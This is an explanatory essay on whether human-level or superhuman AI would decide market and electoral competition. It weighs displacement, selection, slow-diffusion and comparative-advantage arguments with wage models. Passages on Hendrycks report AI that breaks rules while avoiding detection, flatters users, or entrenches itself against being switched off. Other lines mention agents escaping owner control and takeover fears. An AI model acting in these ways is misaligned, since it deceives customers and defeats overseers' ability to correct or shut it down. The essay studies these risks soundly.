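# Would human-level or superhuman AI decide market and democratic competition?

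## What would it mean for AI to be decisive in markets and elections?

Whether human-level or superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) would decide market and democratic competition is a question about who would win customers, contracts and votes if machines could do most of the mental work that people do now. It is also about what would happen to those people. Most adults live on pay from work. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing that pay, and elected officials need the votes of the people who earn it. If AI decided both kinds of competition, people could lose their jobs, their income and their say in politics together.

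In November 2026, Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* that people who fear an AI takeover once expected the worst in perhaps a decade but now talk about the next few years. The magazine added that many premises of their argument remain hotly contested.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions such as buying goods, writing code or contacting people. For example, a system told to keep a warehouse stocked is an agent if it finds suppliers, negotiates with them and places the orders, but a chatbot that drafts one email on request is not. *Human-level AI* is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a competent person, and *superhuman AI* does such work far better than the best people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superhuman AI by this definition, because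 it can only play chess.

An advantage is *decisive* if it settles the outcome of a contest whatever other advantages the rivals have. Many useful advantages don't meet this standard. Suppose two firms sell the same chair, which costs each of them $100 to make and deliver. One firm uses AI agents for purchasing and cuts its cost to $92. Its rival keeps its human buyers but owns a warehouse close to customers, which cuts its cost to $88. The AI helped the first firm, but that firm still loses on price. If the agents had saved $40, the first firm would have won on price despite the rival's warehouse, but the rival might still have won if it held a patent on the chair.

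Elections work the same way. Say a party usually wins a district with 55% of the vote to its opponent's 45%. If the opponent uses AI-written messages to win over two voters in every hundred, it still loses, 53% to 47%. In a district that usually splits 51% to 49%, the same messages flip the seat, but only because the race was already close, and they will stop doing so once the other party buys the same software.

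### Tool, agent and independent actor

"AI wins" can mean different things depending on the AI's role, and people can easily switch meanings partway through an argument.

AI may be a tool that human rivals use. For example, a shopkeeper might use it to forecast demand, or a candidate might use it to draft speeches. In that case, "AI wins" just means that people who use AI beat people who do not, and the advantage mostly cancels when everyone uses it.

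AI may instead be an agent acting for an owner, who sets a goal and lets the AI work out the steps. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that this differs in kind from owning a better tool. An owner who runs many agents in parallel is closer to an employer directing a workforce, and when agents bargain or bid against each other, the outcome may depend on whose agents are better or more numerous. "AI wins" here means that the owner with the stronger agents wins and keeps the proceeds. Sharp and colleagues stress that whether this concentrates power depends on access, because cheap, widely available agents could also let small firms and poorer citizens do what once required expensive staff.

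Finally, AI may be an independent actor, with property or a vote of its own. This is the only role in which the AI itself ends up with the money or the office. The law would have to grant it those rights, or people would have to use their own rights on its behalf. An agent that had escaped its owner's control would also be an independent actor, whatever its legal status.

Workers can lose their jobs in any of these cases. An employer can replace a copywriter with AI even if no AI owns anything. Elections are different from markets because customers can take their money to an AI-run firm, but only humans can vote, however well AI performs. A tool or an agent can therefore win an election only by changing what voters do.

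### The displacement argument

The standard case that people would lose out starts from what machines can do and ends in politics. It runs as follows.

1. **AI can do the work.** AI systems can perform nearly all the tasks for which employers now pay people.
2. **Copies are cheap.** Once one system can do a job, running another copy costs less than hiring another person.
3. **Competition punishes those who keep people.** Firms, parties and states that leave the work to people lose ground to rivals that do not.
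4. **Human work loses its price.** Pay falls, perhaps below what a person can live on.
5. **Institutions that depended on human work stop serving people.** Employers, tax offices and governments no longer need the public, so they have less reason to look after it.

In this argument, people lose their jobs, income and political influence, possibly without anyone intending it. Researchers who worry about the political consequences use the term *gradual disempowerment* for the slow loss of human influence as the economy, state and culture come to need people less.

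Each premise requires different evidence. Tests of AI systems help show whether AI can do the work, provided that the tests resemble the work. Whether copies are cheap depends on the price of *compute*, the computing capacity on which AI systems run. That price includes an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. A chip that does a company's payroll cannot design drugs in the same hour, so a copy that costs almost nothing in electricity may still be expensive once somebody has a better use for the chip.

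The claim about competition needs evidence of how people and AI agents fare when they meet in the same market or campaign, and of whether organisations that keep people shrink. Evidence of AI's ability is not enough. The economics newsletter Faster, Please! made this point in May 2026 in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, arguing that a new record for AI autonomy, which had caused a stir, would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

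Wage data and the history of earlier machines are evidence about the price of human work. Economists distinguish *displacement*, in which people lose tasks, jobs or pay because a machine does the work, from *reinstatement*, in which new tasks arise that employ people. Cheap computers had both effects when they put typists out of work and created jobs for programmers. The premise requires displacement to permanently exceed reinstatement. The objection from comparative advantage must also fail. This is the principle that people can keep work even when machines are better at everything, as long as the machines have something more valuable to do.

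Sharp and colleagues think that agents able to run whole business processes could speed up a shift of income from labour to capital. This would lower the *labour share*, the part of national income paid for work. A falling labour share shows that owners are gaining faster than workers, but not that the price of human work is falling. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which $60 goes to pay. If income doubles to $200 and pay rises to $80, the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, even though workers earn a third more.

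The evidence for the last premise is historical and political. The usual comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue and need little labour from their citizens.

The argument depends on all five of its premises. For example, someone who thought each premise was 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole chain a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵). Someone could also accept only the first four, in which case people would lose their income but keep the votes with which to demand some of it back. And someone who rejects the chain may still fear for democracy for other reasons, such as the possibility that AI turns out to be very good at changing voters' minds.

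### How long and how reliably agents work alone

Most new measurements in late 2026 concern the first premise. The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. In February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

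On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and they need careful handling in any case because METR's researchers often have to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, acknowledged of the earlier set in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The figures also require success only half the time, which is a low bar, and Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this is no evidence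 of reliable performance.

The choice of tasks matters more for this question. METR drew them mainly from software, machine learning and computer security. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the ways in which METR's own researchers said the original tasks differed from real work: a computer could score every task, few tasks punished mistakes or made a limited resource matter, and none involved another agent. Markets and elections have all the features those tasks lacked. Models did much worse when METR tested them on work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

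In *Research acceleration*, an update of 18 November, OpenAI estimated that between March and October the share of its researchers' tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are OpenAI's figures about its own product, and the company warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae noted in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person some effort to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly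 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

A rough sum shows what a 46% success rate is worth to an employer. Take a hundred three-hour tasks, or 300 hours of human work. Agents attempt them all and succeed at 46. If a person needs half an hour to check each result, the staff spend 50 hours on checking and 162 hours on doing the other 54 tasks themselves, 212 hours in total. The employer has saved 29% of the hours and still needs people for the rest. With a success rate of 79% the total would be 113 hours, and with 25% it would be 275, hardly worth the trouble. (The sum leaves out what the agents cost and assumes that the checks catch every failure.)

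Agents can manage a week's work on METR's tasks but fail at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour ones, partly because the two measure human time differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, which would turn a 40-hour task into a four-hour one, close to OpenAI's range. This difference in speed is too small to explain the gap at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Naam's figures are a critic's own estimates, and he adjusted the OpenAI one upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks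 and faulty tools.

The systems of November 2026 are not human-level AI as defined above, though they already outperform people at some tasks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi quotes an OpenAI researcher's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses the best human intelligence "in some domains". Zvi finds that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants.

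It is harder to say how long these limits will last. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the gain, with some uncertainty, to AI assistance. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, not a replacement. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

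### What a copy costs

The second premise looks less secure than the $20 monthly price of a GPT-6.2 Astra subscription suggests, because serious use costs far more. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Infobae reports that agents put in 5.7 working days per researcher each calendar day. If both numbers describe the same typical researcher, a working day of agent time costs about $420. That is well below the daily cost of a skilled engineer, but the agent does not produce the same output in a day.

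METR compared the cost of AI and human work on one task from a public contest, speeding up the training of a small language model. It estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, a figure it calls very uncertain. Six AI models then worked on the same problem with up to $10,000 each. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI was better value only for budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Above that, human labour was cheaper. The strongest of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the threshold may well have changed since.

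## Why might competition favour AI agents over people?

If an AI agent can do a job more cheaply than a person, competition may push employers to use it even if they would rather not. This is the third premise of the displacement argument. It rests on a *selection argument*, in which producers with lower costs survive, whether or not anyone plans it.

An agent may cost less than an employee. It also works faster, runs through the night and can be copied the day demand rises. A firm that uses agents can therefore charge less and draw customers from its rivals. The rivals must adopt agents too or sell at a loss, and those that refuse shrink until they close or are bought. Even an owner who likes her staff can't keep them for long under these conditions, and her own job may come under the same pressure. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank,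 Eisenpress (2024) expects companies to have to adopt AI managers or lose out to those that do.

The argument can hold even if AI isn't better than people at everything, but only if customers care about price and the agents still save the firm money after it has paid for everything they need, including supervision.

### The evolutionary version

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the process is literally natural selection. Selection needs three conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and none of them requires genes. *Variation* means that individuals differ, *retention* means that later individuals resemble earlier ones, and *differential fitness* means that some kinds spread faster than others.

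AI agents plausibly meet all three. They differ in skill and in the goals people give them. Developers build new agents from old ones or imitate a rival's, and customers buy more copies of some than of others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer benefited from Microsoft's monopoly, but users left for Chrome, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same underlying technology.

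Hendrycks also expects selection to work much faster on AI than on living things. A person takes nine months to be born and about 20 years to educate, while copying a program takes almost no time. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so he suggests that an AI might get the equivalent of 11 days of thought for every human second. That figure compares only hardware, and how much sooner an agent finishes a job may also depend on how long it waits for a supplier's reply or a customer's signature.

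Hendrycks's main conclusion is that selection will favour *selfish* AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whether or not it has intentions. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Oversight may weaken in a similar way. If an agent has run good advertising campaigns for a year, the company has less reason to keep paying someone to check them, and it may eventually give the agent a vague goal and a bank account.

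The three conditions alone don't establish this. Dogs also vary, pass on their traits and breed at different rates, but people choose which dogs breed, and most dogs suit their owners well. AI that spreads because customers pay for it is in a similar position, as long as customers can tell whether it serves them. Hendrycks argues that they often can't. An AI can spread by seeming useful, such as by telling people what they already believe, or by making a company so dependent on it that nobody dares to switch it off. The disagreement is largely about how well customers can judge whether an AI serves them.

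The gains from this selection go to the agents' owners, unless AI becomes an independent actor. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI systems with their own rights might operate and evolve outside human control.

### How checking and liability change the price

An accounting firm might spend $100 preparing each tax return, including $30 for someone to sort receipts and fill in forms. If an AI agent can do that part for $3, the cost of a return falls to $73. A rival that keeps its clerks must then find customers willing to pay $27 more.

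Now suppose that an accountant has to check the agent's work at a cost of $20 per return, which raises the total to $93. Suppose also that one return in a hundred contains an error the clerks would not have made, and that each such error costs the firm $1,000 in penalties and compensation. This adds an expected cost of $10 per return and brings the total to $103, so the firm would do better to keep its clerks.

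In this example, adopting the agent pays only if checking and extra liability together cost less than $27. Even a free agent would save only $3 more, while halving the checking would save $10, so the firm should care much more about the agent's reliability than its price. The other $70 of the cost remains until AI or something else reduces it.

Who pays for mistakes matters just as much. If customers bear the cost of errors, a firm that skips the checks can sell at $73 while a careful one needs $93. Competition would then drive out the careful firm, as Hendrycks fears. If the careless firm has to pay for its errors, it may fail instead. Liability laws, or laws that require a person to make certain decisions, can change which firm wins even if the AI stays the same.

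The net saving also determines how quickly selection works. If firms run by agents had 5% of a market and their sales grew 10% a year relative to everyone else's, they would reach half the market in about 31 years. With relative growth of 50% a year, they would take a little over seven. A small advantage therefore gives other firms decades to adapt, copy the method or ask for protection.

### Parties and governments

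People often extend the argument to politics. Eisenpress predicts that parties that use AI effectively will win elections against those that lag behind. On this view, parties start with voter targeting, then let AI help write their programmes and choose their candidates, because they would lose otherwise. Hendrycks makes a similar claim about countries that resist handing decisions to AI.

Lower costs help a party less directly than they help a firm, which can cut its price when its costs fall. Voters don't pay a price when they choose a party. If a party halves the cost of a leaflet, it can print twice as many for the same money, but that helps only if the extra leaflets change somebody's mind.

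Parties also survive defeat. A party that loses with 48% of the vote keeps most of its supporters and stands again, whereas a firm that sells below cost runs out of money. Hendrycks stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations that pass, but a legislature elected every two years has only five elections in a decade. Scandals, recessions and unpopular candidates also affect each result, so it would be hard for selection to favour the parties with the best software.

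Governments face even less of this pressure at home. If a tax office keeps its human staff, no cheaper tax office takes its place, and most citizens can't easily move abroad. The parallel with firms is more convincing in war, where a state that falls behind may lose territory or cease to exist, and to some extent when states compete for investment. Unlike customers, who can only choose among the firms on offer, voters can also elect a government that changes the rules under which firms compete.

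### The case for slow diffusion

Firms may take a long time to feel the pressure even where the argument holds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories and expects its effects to unfold over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their workshops around them.

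In a guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that AI has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take longest because many people have to change at once. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Better AI doesn't remove obstacles of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation holds up the rest. They add that competition in legal services can turn the gains into an arms race. One would expect much the same between two political campaigns.

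As evidence, they report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But they also report that use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically in August 2025. Some obstacles to adoption evidently come from product design, and a company can remove those quickly.

AI adoption among American firms has been steady but limited. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, as reported by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had forecast. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six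 months, but it grew by 14%.

The longer trend is harder to read because the survey question changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025, only about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used in any business function. Poleg, who charts the series, warns against attributing all of the jump at that point to growth.

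Larger firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Those workers did not necessarily use AI themselves, and a firm may count as a user because its marketing staff drafted some adverts with a chatbot. Most of the large firms using AI were large already, so the figures don't show that AI made them grow. To test the selection argument, economists would need to know whether firms that hand work to agents take customers from similar firms that don't.

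### More code, few more releases

One would expect the argument to hold first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and agents are good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next.

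With all the tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more *commits*, which are saved sets of changes to code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more *releases*, the finished versions for people to use. The paper attributes the difference to work that people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release.

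Their model shows why more code may not help much. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with further effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and the effort stays fixed, the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output grows when the earlier output grows by 1%, for small changes. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the next stage's output grows by 24% when the earlier output rises to 2.8 times its old level, and its growth approaches 26% as the earlier output rises without limit. The formula holds developers' effort at the later stage fixed, so they could do better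 than this by spending less time writing and more time reviewing.

More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The authors can't tell whether the apps were poor or people need more time to find them. Their data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where some of the gains may be. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, although the authors found no difference in trends before adoption.

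Another estimate of AI's effect on coding is far smaller. According to the abstract of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this has raised online code contributions by only 3.6%.

### Are the bottlenecks temporary?

One reply is that people review AI's work because AI still makes mistakes, and that they will stop when it makes fewer. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the claim that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is in wide use. It suggests that an AI that became superhuman at coding might pick up general skills, such as planning, and need little practice in other fields.

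The software study gives this reply some support. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the limit disappears if AI can do every stage without review. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, compared with 10% for autocomplete, so newer tools have reached later stages of the work. The model also implies that a gain of the same size has more effect at stages closer to the finished product. A modest improvement in AI that reviews code could therefore matter more than another large increase in the amount of code.

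But some checks exist for reasons other than AI's mistakes. A hospital may need a doctor's signature because the law requires it, and a company may want a named person to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these checks to remain as AI improves, though they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

If the bottlenecks are easing, releases and people's use of them should start to catch up with commits. Firms should spend fewer hours checking each piece of AI work without paying out more for errors, and insurers should charge no more to cover an agent than a person. Above all, firms that cut their human reviewers should take customers from those that keep them. If most firms adopt AI agents and none of this happens, the slow-diffusion account will look much stronger. A fall in checking alone would prove little, because firms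 under pressure may drop checks they still need.

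## Would comparative advantage keep people employed?

Even if the bottlenecks ease and AI becomes better than people at every job, people may still find paid work, because a producer that is better at everything can't do everything at once.

The economist David Ricardo gave the classic example of comparative advantage in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book on political economy. In England, it takes 100 men a year to make a batch of cloth and 120 men to make a batch of wine. In Portugal, it takes 90 men to make the cloth and 80 to make the wine. Portugal has an *absolute advantage* in both goods because it produces more from the same inputs. If each country makes one batch of each good, they need 390 men in total. If England makes both batches of cloth and Portugal makes both batches of wine, they need only 360. When they swap a batch of cloth for a batch of wine, England saves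 the work of 20 men and Portugal saves the work of ten.

England should make the cloth because it has a *comparative advantage* in cloth, meaning it gives up less of other goods to make it. England gives up 0.83 batches of wine (100/120) for each batch of cloth, while Portugal gives up 1.13 (90/80).

### An AI and a cook

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that can write reports and operate kitchen robots.

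| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Suppose an AI and a person each work for an hour, and five meals must be cooked. If the AI cooks, it spends six minutes on the meals and writes 90 reports in the remaining time. The person writes one report, for a total of 91. If the person spends the hour cooking, the AI writes 100 reports. The person should therefore cook, even though the AI cooks ten times as fast.

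This arrangement produces the most, but the person's pay depends on what the AI costs. Suppose anyone can rent the AI for *r* dollars an hour and start a business with it, which economists call *free entry*. Then nobody can charge more than r/50 for a meal, because a rival could rent the AI and sell meals for less. As long as the AI cooks some of the meals people buy, the price is r/50, and a person who cooks five meals an hour earns r/10.

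If the AI rents for $100 an hour, a meal costs $2 and the cook earns $10 an hour. If it rents for $1 an hour, a meal costs two cents and she earns ten cents an hour. In both cases, an hour's pay buys her five meals or ten reports. She could write only one report in that hour herself, so she gains from trade, and her gain doesn't shrink as AI gets cheaper.

She would struggle to afford things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as housing. If her room costs $600 a month, she can earn the rent in 60 hours at $10 an hour. At ten cents an hour, she would need 6,000 hours, and a month has only about 730. Her landlord has no reason to charge less if somebody else will pay $600 for the space, perhaps to house computers.

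### Smith's case for well-paid work

The cook's pay therefore depends on whether AI stays expensive to use. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith gives a reason to think it might. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to today's.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it as a doctor would produce $1,000 less. It therefore makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better. If AI also makes society extremely rich, customers may happily pay $300 for a haircut.

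The argument holds only if the supply of AI has a limit that doesn't apply to people. Smith thinks compute could be that limit, because people don't need compute to work. Energy wouldn't qualify, because people need it too. He points to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he infers that something other than energy makes chips expensive to produce.

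Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that his argument would hold however much compute there was, because a society with more AI would be richer and want more from AI, which would bid up the value of AI's best uses.

That reply is too strong. A resource can be very valuable in total even when one more unit of it is worth little. A household would pay a lot for its first few litres of water each day, but it uses the last hundred on the lawn, and tap water is priced low because suppliers can cheaply provide more. If engineering firms would pay $2,000 for compute that costs $50 to supply, chip makers can profit by building more until the gap closes. Smith's conclusion holds only if something stops them from doing so.

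Garicano's formal model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) shows how demand for compute could keep pace with supply. When compute is scarce relative to the problems worth giving to AI, it has a price, and people's time is valuable because it saves compute. If there is more compute than these problems require, and AI can solve them without human help, the price of compute falls to zero and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

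Entrepreneurs can prevent this glut if they turn people's needs into new problems for AI at a low enough cost. Suppose an AI's work on a problem is worth $100 on average. If it costs $40 to specify the problem, supply the data and check the result, compute can rent for $60. If it costs $95, compute can rent for only $5. In both cases people have work and compute has a positive price, but that price can be very low. Garicano also assumes that each new problem costs the same to prepare. If entrepreneurs instead started with the problems that were cheapest to prepare, the price of compute would fall as those ran out.

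It is hard to tell from existing jobs whether people keep them because compute is scarce. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that radiologists keep the parts of their job that require context because the compute needed to replace them could diagnose thousands of other scans. AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their wages have reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to unusual cases and legal liability, which keep a person involved. If he is right, cheaper compute won't put radiologists out of work, but more reliable AI or a change in the law might.

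Smith's position is more cautious than his headline. Steve Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith* reproduces emails from March 2024 in which Newman asked why someone who cared only about output would spend resources on feeding workers instead of building chip factories. Smith answered that this depends on the technology. He agreed that many people could become very poor if AI replaced every human skill, had no natural or legal limits, and its wealth was not shared. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added a preface to stress that good jobs were possible, not certain, and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

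### When people and AI need the same resources

Similarly, in Ricardo's example, England keeps its cloth industry only because English capital stays in England. Ricardo wrote that if capital and workers could move freely, making both wine and cloth in Portugal would benefit English capitalists and the consumers of both countries. He thought most investors kept their money at home because they feared losing control of it abroad and were attached to their own country.

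Little of this reluctance protects human workers from AI. A property company can turn an office into a data centre without leaving the country.

The cook's position gets much worse once she needs something that the AI could use. Suppose she and the AI each need a place in a kitchen, which rents for $3 an hour. An AI-cooked meal now costs (r + 3)/50, so her five meals sell for (r + 3)/10. After paying for the kitchen, she keeps r/10 − $2.70. If the AI rents for $100 an hour, that leaves her $7.30. If it rents for $1, she loses $2.60 an hour, so no restaurant would take her even if she worked for free, and she would do better writing reports at home for a cent an hour.

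Everyone always has a comparative advantage in something. But an employer has to provide space, equipment and supervision, and people can end up without jobs if these are worth more when AI uses them. Horses lost their place in cities in much the same way. Smith recognises the danger, and says that if energy were the only limit on making compute, it could make economic sense to let people starve to run more AI. He expects governments to prevent this.

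### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push wages too low to live on. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work and any jobs that appear later. This is a higher standard than human-level AI, which only has to do mental work.

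He starts from the premise that in a competitive market, an employer will pay a worker up to the value of what one more worker adds to output. If AI can do any job, each copy of it is in effect another worker. But production also needs *fixed factors*, inputs such as land that nobody can expand quickly. As more workers share the same land, each additional worker adds less output.

A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Let total output be

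Y = A · F^(1−a) · L^a.

Here L is the number of workers, counting both people and AI copies that do the same work. F is the amount of the fixed factor, A is the level of technology, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to workers of both kinds. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

w = a · A · F^(1−a) · L^(a−1) = a · A · (F/L)^(1−a).

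If a is 0.6 and L rises a thousandfold while F and A stay the same, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.4), or about 0.06. Someone who earned $30 an hour would earn about $1.90, while output would rise about 63-fold (1,000^0.6). The wage is measured in goods, so the fall already accounts for everything AI makes cheaper. To keep the wage the same, A would have to rise about 16-fold (1,000^0.4).

Barnett writes the formula slightly differently, starting with Y = A·L^a·K^b, where K is physical capital such as factories and roads. The wage is then a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. He also adds land, W, as a third input with exponent c, so that a + b + c = 1. If neither capital nor land grows, we can combine them into the single factor F, and his formula gives the same 6%. This assumption gives the harshest version of his argument, and he doesn't expect capital to stay fixed forever. In the short run, he thinks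 AI may multiply faster than the things it works with. The world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. In the long run, he expects land and energy to be the main limits.

For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down to subsistence wherever farmland was scarce. But wages could not stay below subsistence, because people starved and the remaining workers became more valuable. AI removes this floor, because AI copies keep working as long as they earn enough to cover their own costs. Barnett expects those costs to be lower than what a person needs to live.

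He guesses, without deriving the numbers from the formula, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. He is still broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could have income from investments, welfare or charity.

Barnett doesn't reject comparative advantage, but he points out that it is compatible with any wage, however low. His disagreement with Smith is about whether anything will limit the supply of AI.

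His argument also requires AI to replace people completely, which may take longer than tests of individual systems suggest. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the reverse scores. Its model rates a firm by the harmonic mean of its average scores at the two tasks, so either person alone rates 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both rates 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would beat either person alone but lose to the team. An AI that scored 6 at both would normally beat the team, unless its copies worked together badly. The paper cites tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, though newer agents may do better. It also notes that people's skills earn a premium because their supply is fixed, while anyone can copy an AI's skills for the price of the compute.

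### What could hold wages up?

The 6% figure assumes that capital stays fixed, but AI workers would build more factories, roads and machines. If capital grows as fast as the number of workers, the wage falls only to L^(−c) times its original level, where L is the factor by which the number of workers grows and c is the share of income that goes to land and other resources that cannot grow. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses nearly the same formula and sets c at 10% for illustration. At that share, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital halves the wage, and cutting it to 6% would take a trillionfold increase. Most of the fall in the first calculation therefore came from holding capital fixed.

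The 10% is an assumption, and the formula keeps it constant however crowded the world becomes. If land or energy proved hard to replace, its share would rise and wages would fall faster. Halving wages would also be disastrous for people already poor.

In Korinek and Suh's model, investors add machines until the yearly return just covers wear, set at 10% of a machine's price, and the cost of waiting for their money, set at 4%. Wages then stop falling, and a worker earns the same as a machine that does the same work, or 14% of its price each year. Her pay therefore depends, like the cook's, on the price of the machine that could replace her. She earns $28,000 a year if that machine costs $200,000, but only $2,800 if it costs $20,000.

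Better technology could also raise wages. If the number of AI workers doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in 20 years. With capital and land both fixed, A would have to grow nearly 15% a year to keep wages steady. If capital kept up and only land was fixed, with a 10% share, 3.5% a year would be enough. Both figures are well above the 1% that Barnett calls modest, but AI may speed up research enough to reach the lower one. Barnett thinks wages may hold steady or rise for many years for this reason. In Korinek and Suh's model, automating research can make wages grow without limit. They expect fixed resources to slow both research and production eventually, but they don't model automated research and fixed resources together.

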